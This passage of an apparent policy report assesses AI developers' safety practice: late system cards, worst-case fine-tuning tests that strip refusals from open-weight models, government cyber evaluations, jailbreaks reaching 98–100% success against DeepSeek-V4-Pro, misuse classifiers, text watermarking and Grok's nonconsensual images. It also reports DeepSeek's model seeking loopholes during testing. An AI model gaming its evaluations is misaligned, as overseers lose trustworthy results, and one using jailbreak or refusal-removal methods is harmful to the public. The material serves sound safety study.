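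xAI showed in November that it could publish on time. A copy of its news index on Longterm Wiki dates the release of Grok 4.1 to 17 November, the same day as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Three months later it opened a public beta of Grok 4.20 and took seven weeks to publish the card. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on its card.

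SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) without delay. The card is dated 12 August, which the company's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* gives as the date the model reached the European market. Five days later, SpaceXAI corrected the results of several tests, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on release day and corrected the model's health results on 22 September, according to OpenAI's change log (2026).

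The risk of such corrections is a poor reason to release a model without a card, though it could justify delaying both. A dated list of changes deals with most of the problem of errors in the first version, because anyone who relied on it can see what was wrong.

### Which releases need a card

OpenAI never promised a system card for every model, and when it released GPT-4.1 it said the model did not need one because it was not "frontier". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitments probably did not cover GPT-4.1 either. The comparison with the reasoning models is a little odd, however, because GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April, two days before the public could use o3 and o4-mini. The blogger Simon Willison noted that people had already been using GPT-4.1 under a codename for two weeks.

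OpenAI was also telling customers that GPT-4.1 was a substantial improvement. In its launch announcement, it said paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time. OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but below the level that would have stopped its release. Nobody outside the company knows whether the more capable GPT-4.1 stayed below that level. This report classifies the system card as "unused" and the tests OpenAI ran as "undisclosed".

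A new model should have a system card if it differs in any way that matters for safety from a model that already has one, even if it is weaker than the company's best model. A weaker model can still have different safeguards or be the most capable one that a particular group of customers can use. By that standard, GPT-4.1 needed at least a short card.

The word "frontier" can narrow other promises too. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed its description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". It explained that this matched the original wording, so the change corrected the description without weakening the commitment. But Anthropic still has to decide which later models count as frontier.

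Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" describe the terms of access, not the model's abilities. There is a case for a lighter reporting duty for previews, since a preview may last only a few weeks and the developer may replace the model before a long report is ready. But people could use the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview through two Google services, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students. A preview label would not deter someone seeking help with a weapon. A short card with the main test results and the version's date would have been enough for a preview.

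A preview may also never become a final release. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote saying that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Whether xAI published the Grok 4.20 card on time depends on which release date is used. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April 2026 as the date of general availability on its platform, a week after the date on the card, so by that measure xAI was early. But xAI stated in the card that the model was already available in its consumer apps. The British lawmakers' definition, the point of public access, is much harder to manipulate.

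Google used the phrase "once per model family" about its fuller safety reports. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, although fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour. Google's later practice was better than he feared, at least in the number of documents. The index lists separate cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, and for specialised models such as Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

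Other developers have found ways to document related models with little extra work. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, and another a week later on its "dots" agents, which run on Astra. SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 a full card even though it describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. An appendix is adequate if the developer has tested the new model and reports its results separately.

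### Publication under California's law

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a risk summary by release. The delays in the table continue after that date, which suggests the law did not sharply change practice. The longest delay for which both dates are known, for Grok 4.20, began about six weeks after the law took effect, and Grok 4.5 had a shorter one in July.

xAI can't have been unaware of the law. In the framework that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December, the company stated that the document complied with it. That doesn't prove that the two delayed cards broke the law. xAI may have published the required summary separately, or it may argue that a beta is not yet a deployment. The second argument is unavailable for Grok 4.5, which customers could use from the day it launched.

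Several developers published reports on release day in 2026, but some had done so before SB 53 applied. OpenAI published one with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and xAI published one with Grok 4.1 that November. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, so xAI could have been preparing for it, but the European rules and the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are equally plausible explanations. The evidence is consistent with the law having had a modest effect, but doesn't establish that it did.

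SB 53 sets a due date, which the earlier promises lacked. A three-week wait like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now count as late if the developer had not published the required summary elsewhere. Outsiders can't judge lateness without knowing when a document first appeared, and they often can't tell from Google's index because it gives only the date of the latest update. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the update date is the release date, so the card was on time. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and the index lists its card as updated on 13 October. The card may have been published on the day of the announcement or nearly two weeks late, and Google could show which by adding the original publication date.

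## Testing open-weight models for dangerous capabilities

A late system card matters more when the developer has also published the weights. If Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro had found something alarming during the three weeks when the model was available without a card, Google could have restricted the model or switched it off. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, can't do the same with Kimi K3 because it posted the weights for download on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Only tests done before that day could have changed the decision to publish them.

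### What a developer gives up with the weights

The developer of a hosted model can update its filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls over copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers.

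Fine-tuning also removes the model's trained refusals more easily than it undoes data filtering, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

Testing an open-weight model in its released form can be badly misleading. Until 2025, developers of these models usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that the key flaw of such tests is that they don't account for a determined attacker, who will change the model first.

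An open-weight release also needs a larger safety margin. Users will later connect the model to better search tools and software than were available when it was tested. If such tools make a hosted model more dangerous, its developer can test it again and tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for those improvements before release.

### How a worst-case test works

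A worst-case test measures what a capable attacker could get out of the model after altering it. The developer first describes the attacker's assumed skills, money and time. Zhang argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

The developer then trains the refusals out of a copy of the model and checks that this hasn't damaged its general ability. It gives the copy tools, such as a web browser, and trains it further in the dangerous field. Finally, it runs its dangerous-capability tests on the altered copy, which it never releases.

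The developer should compare the model's scores with a level of ability it considers too dangerous to release, and with the scores of open-weight models that are already available. The second comparison shows the marginal risk, meaning the danger this release would add. Someone with the authority to stop the release should see both comparisons.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, mainly on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. It examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level of OpenAI's safety framework, either in biology and chemistry or in cyber attacks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

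Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could collect data on harmful subjects but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team simulated the attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which are better than most attackers could expect to have.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cyber attacks, it trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions and kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

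The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The team also tested three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further biology tests.

On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

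The fine-tuned model did less well on practical problems and was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with web access.

Fine-tuning hardly helped with cyber attacks. The score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and dropping promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking itself.

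OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

This is good evidence that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold, but it doesn't prove it. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They tested a near-final version of the model rather than the released one. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added, which makes the result more cautious.

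The comparison with existing open models can also be abused. Each developer can say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, and these small increases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute danger as well. OpenAI considered both absolute and relative danger, so its decision did not depend on the comparison, which is the weaker argument.

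A developer with less money could learn much of what OpenAI learned about the danger by removing a model's refusals, connecting decent tools and running the standard tests. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. In cyber, where the original model never refused, none of the extra methods improved results by more than four percentage points. The expensive specialist training added little in either field, although a stronger model might gain more from it.

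The worst-case testing method was published in August 2025, after DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 came out earlier that year, so it is unfair to blame their developers for not following it. But researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning removes refusals, and ordinary dangerous-capability tests already existed. Developers of the 2026 models can't claim they had no published example of a worst-case test.

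### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no chapter on safety. Its evaluation chapters cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work. They include no test of whether the models could help with biological or cyber attacks, although the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was among the strongest open models of its time.

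The report on the next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), does include three cyber benchmarks. On ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash scored 15.3%, up from 1.8% for the previous Flash model and 5.4% for V4-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7%. On CyberGym, V4.1-Flash scored 88.1%, compared with Sol's 84.5%, but DeepSeek noticed that V4.1-Flash sometimes looked for loopholes during testing, so its score may be too high.

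DeepSeek presents these figures as achievements. It calls the model the best open one for cyber security, acknowledges that attackers can use such abilities, and encourages people to use them responsibly. In the discussion, DeepSeek does not specify a capability level at which it would have kept the weights private.

"Partial" is the right label for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The benchmarks show outsiders how fast the model's cyber abilities have grown, which a statement that DeepSeek had found the model safe would not have done. But they cover only one of several dangers, and the report includes no conclusion from them about the release. Cost is an unlikely explanation for the missing tests, because DeepSeek trains its agents in millions of simultaneous test environments and a set of biology questions would add little to that work.

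Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), compares the model's performance with that of its rivals. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi found almost nothing about risks or safeguards in the company's technical blog post. That is a poor sign but not proof of a lapse, because Moonshot may have included a dangerous-capability test in the detailed technical report it published with the weights eleven days later.

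Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The company had agreed at the Seoul AI summit to publish a framework by February 2025. It has broken that promise if it has published no framework at all, but it may have kept its promise if it has a general framework and only lacks one specific to GLM-5.2.

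### What outside testers found

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. They first published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot began offering the model online and four days before it released the weights.

In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

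The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result was the ability to run arbitrary code, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the leading models but could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. In a simulated network attack, it completed an average of 17 steps and succeeded in one attempt in ten. The success rate matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly, even though the average makes the model look safely behind. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

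Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. For the American models, the testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the comparison shows the difference in ability and understates how much easier the open model is to misuse.

This was a preliminary test of one kind of danger, and the assessment describes no attempt to fine-tune the model. Moonshot offered the model online for eleven days before it released the weights, and said it was using the time to settle technical details with partners. Nothing indicates that it made the release depend on the British and American results. A developer could improve on this at little cost by making the interval longer and promising to keep the weights private if outside tests go badly, since it would still earn money from the hosted model while it waited.

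FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks or terrorism. In each field, jailbreaks succeeded in 98 to 100% of attempts. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

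Someone had already shared one of the jailbreaks on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. DeepSeek could have found this weakness before release by trying known jailbreaks on the new model, which takes minutes.

Testing V4-Pro's refusals is useful even though fine-tuning can remove them, because the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and few people own the hardware to run it, let alone fine-tune it. Struppek and colleagues tested the model through DeepSeek's own online service, which is how an attacker with little money would reach it. DeepSeek controls that service and can add a classifier to it at any time.

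SaferAI, another nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks useful for either research or weapons. The model refused none of them and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. These findings are second-hand and lack detailed scores, but the joint government assessment gives independent figures for GLM-5.2's cyber ability.

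Outside testers have paid much less attention to biology. Zvi was concerned that open models get no standard biology tests. SaferAI's work is an exception, and there are a few others. One is *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which examined Kimi K3's knowledge of subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses two weeks after the weights came out. Agarwal tested both the downloadable weights and Moonshot's filtered service, which was sensible because attackers can choose either.

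The table shows the evidence on the leading releases. "Not checked" means that a test may or may not exist, so it is not evidence against the developer.

| Model | Developer's published dangerous-capability test | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Biology and cyber, with refusals trained away | SecureBio: biology, before release |
| DeepSeek R1 | Not checked | OpenAI and SecureBio: biology (version R1-0528) |
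| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | Not checked | OpenAI: biology |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None in the evaluation chapters of its report; cyber scores in the later V4.1-Flash report | FAR.AI: refusals; AISI: cyber |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Not checked | SaferAI: cyber and biology; AISI and CAISI: cyber |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Not checked | AISI and CAISI: cyber; Agarwal: several risks |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Three cyber benchmarks, presented as performance | Not checked |
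| Llama 4 (Meta), Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), later Qwen models (Alibaba), MiMo-V2.6 (Xiaomi), Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked |

Given SemiAnalysis's count of published safety tests, it is unlikely that a full set of tests is missing from the middle column where it has gaps for Chinese developers. A test of a single danger could still be missing, and the count did not cover Llama 4 or Mistral Large 4.

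### How far the developers' defences go

Open-weight models trail the frontier, and their developers say so. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 is weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning. Before Kimi K3, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on short cyber tasks, according to Zvi.

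A model that trails the frontier may also fall outside the wording of earlier promises. Z.ai could argue that it never promised under the Seoul commitments to test GLM-5.2. European law can still cover such a model because its threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute, regardless of how the model compares with others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, not counting any later training. This is just under the threshold, but the estimate is too rough to establish which side the model is on.

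The lag is less convincing as an argument that open models aren't dangerous. A weaker open model can still be dangerous when a stronger closed one exists, because the closed model comes with classifiers, monitoring and a company that can ban users. The lag is also short. Zhang cites an estimate that open models are six months to a year behind. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, so if that estimate holds for biology, open models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. Nobody has shown that they did, but a developer releasing a leading open model in the summer of 2026 had good reason to check.

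*Chinese developers already work under safety rules.* China regulates what AI systems produce, so developers there can't ignore safety altogether. But the rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, as Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters. A model can pass a test of political content and still help someone attack a hospital's network. The rules do weaken one excuse for not testing for such misuse, because a company that already pays people to test its model's answers would find it easier to add questions about pathogens than a company starting from nothing.

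American oversight has a similar gap, because the White House's voluntary 30-day review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Zvi notes that Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for that review, but given the gap, this is weak evidence about Moonshot.

*The developers may have run tests without publishing them.* This is a good reason to keep describing V4-Pro's private testing as "undisclosed". Zhipu says it commissioned outside tests, and other companies may have done so without mentioning it. Some details, such as the exact questions and the model's best answers, should stay private.

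Developers have a weaker case for keeping secret whether they tested a model, which fields they covered and what they concluded. OpenAI published all of this for gpt-oss without giving attackers instructions they could use. Businesses that run an open-weight model on their own servers need the results more than customers of a hosted model do, because they have to add the safeguards themselves. DeepSeek published its cyber scores when they made the model look good, so it can't object in principle to disclosing such figures.

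*Openness has benefits.* Researchers can study an open model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow, and users don't depend on a few companies. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

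Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to cover them all, and cites early polling of experts that leans towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The Hugging Face case is evidence for Delangue's side, but it involved a technology company with unusual expertise.

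Even if Delangue is right about the benefits of releasing open models, that doesn't justify releasing them untested. A worst-case test delays the benefits by some weeks, and users of the hosted version may not have to wait at all. If the result is bad, the developer has to decide whether the help to defenders is worth the help to attackers. It can't decide that sensibly without testing the model.

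## Safeguards on released products

After releasing a hosted model, the developer can still screen requests and answers, watermark the model's text, block certain kinds of images and choose which customers can use its most dangerous abilities. The costs of these safeguards differ greatly, since screening with a classifier mostly takes computing power, while restricting a release means giving up sales.

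### How misuse classifiers work

Classifiers can catch dangerous requests and answers that get past a model's trained refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds them. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed (a recipe for mustard) and what isn't (a recipe for mustard gas). Claude then writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates some of them and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers, adding harmless queries from a contractor to the training data so that the classifiers learn not to block such queries. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new samples.

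In a test of a prototype safeguard, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

By February 2025, Anthropic had a version of its classifiers that needed less compute. When it tested 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model without the classifiers and 4.4% against the model with them. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, whereas it could fix them in a live product.

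### What the classifiers cost

The February 2025 version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate on users' ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported a computing overhead of about 1%. The system saves computing power by working in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens every exchange, using calculations that the model makes anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little more computing power but does not by itself block a harmless request. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. According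 to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper, the system uses a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the larger classifier on every exchange. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours testing it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

Suppose a developer has an annual computing budget of $5 billion and spends $2 billion of it answering customers' queries. The classifier's overhead applies only to the $2 billion, because training doesn't need the classifier.

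| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing overhead | 23.7% | 1% |
| Yearly cost | $474 million | $20 million |
| Share of the whole computing budget | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Wrongful refusals per 10 billion harmless requests | 38 million | 5 million |

A developer that can't get more chips has to serve fewer customers instead. The same chips would handle about 19% fewer requests with the early version and about 1% fewer with the later one. Anthropic measured these percentages on its own models, so another company's figures could differ. A developer that screens only its most capable models would also need less extra computing power.

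The average refusal rate understates the burden on specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the general exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

Newer models vary widely in how often they refuse biological requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to assess biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless sequences and 83% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. These refusals may come from the models' training as well as from classifiers, but the Opus results suggest that a developer can spare biologists most wrongful refusals without giving up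 much protection.

A computing overhead of 24% was a serious burden in early 2025, and a developer could reasonably have looked for a more efficient method. At 1%, the overhead is a poor excuse for not screening, and the only real objection left is the harm to legitimate scientists.

### Which developers run them

Anthropic turned on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as one half of its ASL-3 standard; the other half covers the security of model weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards that year. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that the three companies could not rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon, and that they reported adding protections including real-time monitoring. OpenAI later adopted classifiers that read the model's internal activity, at least against cyber abuse of GPT-5.6.

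The companies differ more in what they disclose. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards. The post accepted that Google used classifiers, but the strength of Google's protection was undisclosed.

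xAI had filters too. By November 2025, xAI was rejecting requests to Grok 4.1 about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material before the model answered them. It trained these filters on a mixture of invented and real traffic. In the card for Grok 4.20 five months later, xAI still listed real-time safety monitoring as something to explore. "Partial" is a fair label for that model, since xAI screened requests but described no comparable check on answers.

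However, in September 2026 LatchBio, a biology software company, found that the version of Grok 4.6 then on sale did better than any other model on its biosecurity benchmark, which rewards refusing disguised dangerous requests and completing legitimate research. The refusals came mainly from the model itself rather than from input classifiers, so a well-trained model can evidently do well without a strong filter. But a fixed benchmark is a much easier test than thousands of hours of determined attack, which trained refusals have usually failed to withstand.

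### How a text watermark works

Language models write one token at a time and usually have several good candidates for the next one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (January 2023) showed how to hide a pattern in those choices. Before each token, software uses a key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the chance of a green one. The sorting changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens to check for it.

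If half of the vocabulary is green at each token, a human writer will use about 100 green tokens in 200 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts. Short texts give weaker evidence. A text with 18 green tokens out of 25 has a slightly higher proportion than 140 out of 200, but about one in 46 human passages of that length would have at least 18 by chance. The paper reports detection from as few as 25 tokens, but at that level of confidence nearly all of them must be green.

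Watermarking text doesn't require retraining the model, and the detector can run without the model. Watermarking works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code, and editing weakens the mark, so the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

### OpenAI's unreleased detector

On 4 August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a reliable way to detect text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. The newspaper cited internal documents and unnamed people, one of whom said that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI had debated the project for two years and the tool had been ready for a year, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that the documents described the watermark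 as 99.9% effective when there was enough text.

OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had developed a text watermark, and said it was still considering whether to release it while it researched alternatives. The claim that the watermark had been ready for a year comes from the newspaper, not from OpenAI.

Concern about losing users was one reason for the delay. In an internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said a detector would put them off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). Digital Trends describes the result more strongly, as 30% who would leave for another model. People who say they will leave often stay, but losing even a tenth of that group would have been expensive. Respondents to a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 favoured a detection tool by four to one (Willison, 2024), but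 these supporters weren't necessarily OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI had other reasons for not releasing the tool. Digital Trends reports that 69% of users expected it to be unreliable and lead to false accusations of cheating. A professor at Texas A&M University had already failed a whole class by mistake for supposedly using ChatGPT. But the survey measured users' fears rather than the detector's error rate, which OpenAI could have published. The company also feared that outsiders would figure out how the watermark worked and build tools to remove it. That is a good reason to restrict access to the detector, but a weaker reason to leave all text unmarked.

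Columbia Journalism Review compared the case with OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House of "robust technical mechanisms" that tell users when content is AI-generated. That summary seems to cover text, but the detailed commitments mention only audio and visual content. OpenAI therefore did not clearly break a promise by leaving the measure unused from 2023 until the autumn of 2026.

In 2024, Google put its SynthID watermark on text from the Gemini website and app, then published the method for others to use. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) calls this the first real-world use of a watermark on a language model. The same paper found no watermark in text from the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which other companies build on, as Google's own account had indicated. Although Google's use was partial, it shows that a large company could watermark a popular product's text two years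 before any law required it.

### Where the EU's marking duty stands

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

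Developers can comply with the marking rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, separate from the one on safety and security. The code specifies two layers of marking, an invisible watermark and, where the file format allows, digitally signed information about the file's origin, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act : comment l'article 50 impose le marquage des contenus générés*. It doesn't require a watermark on ordinary text shorter than 200 tokens. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*.

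Anthropic chose the broader approach. In August it announced that it would mark text from Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August onwards, wherever people use them and including through the programming interface, according to *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content* (Canakci, 2026). Some writers objected that work they had only edited with Claude would carry a mark, and others feared that watermarking would make the prose worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports Anthropic's answer that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and adds no running cost, because it adds no tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. Both have an interest in saying so, but Bontcheva's explanation is consistent with the 200-token limit.

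OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports that the company's watermark, textGrain, was to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users on all plans within weeks, but only in the EU. Developers using the API have to switch the watermark on themselves. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector at first, so teachers can't yet check essays with it.

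This rollout may not be late, because ChatGPT was on the market long before August. OpenAI can argue that it therefore had until 2 December, unless regulators treat a new model inside ChatGPT as a new system. By 13 August, Search Engine Journal had found no specific Meta or Microsoft policy on marking text, so their practice at that date counts as "undisclosed".

### Grok and images of real people

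In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of these images an hour without the subjects' consent, and that the victims included children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* puts the total in the tens of thousands. Several governments demanded data from the company or threatened to suspend the service.

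Developers can limit such images with data filters, refusal training and classifiers, which can check both the request and the finished picture. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, it said that it blocked sexual deepfakes and applied stricter limits on nudity when a real person was involved. This doesn't prove that its blocks always worked, but it shows that a direct competitor of xAI had recognised the danger and announced a safeguard nine months earlier. xAI also knew how to build filters, since it already screened requests to Grok 4.1 for child sexual abuse material, according to the Grok 4.1 model card. The card covers a language model, so it doesn't show which filters xAI applied to the image tool.

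On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, who could still make the same images as before. On 14 January, the company announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, which also applied to subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* adds that xAI said it would also block the generation of such images where they are illegal. On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working.

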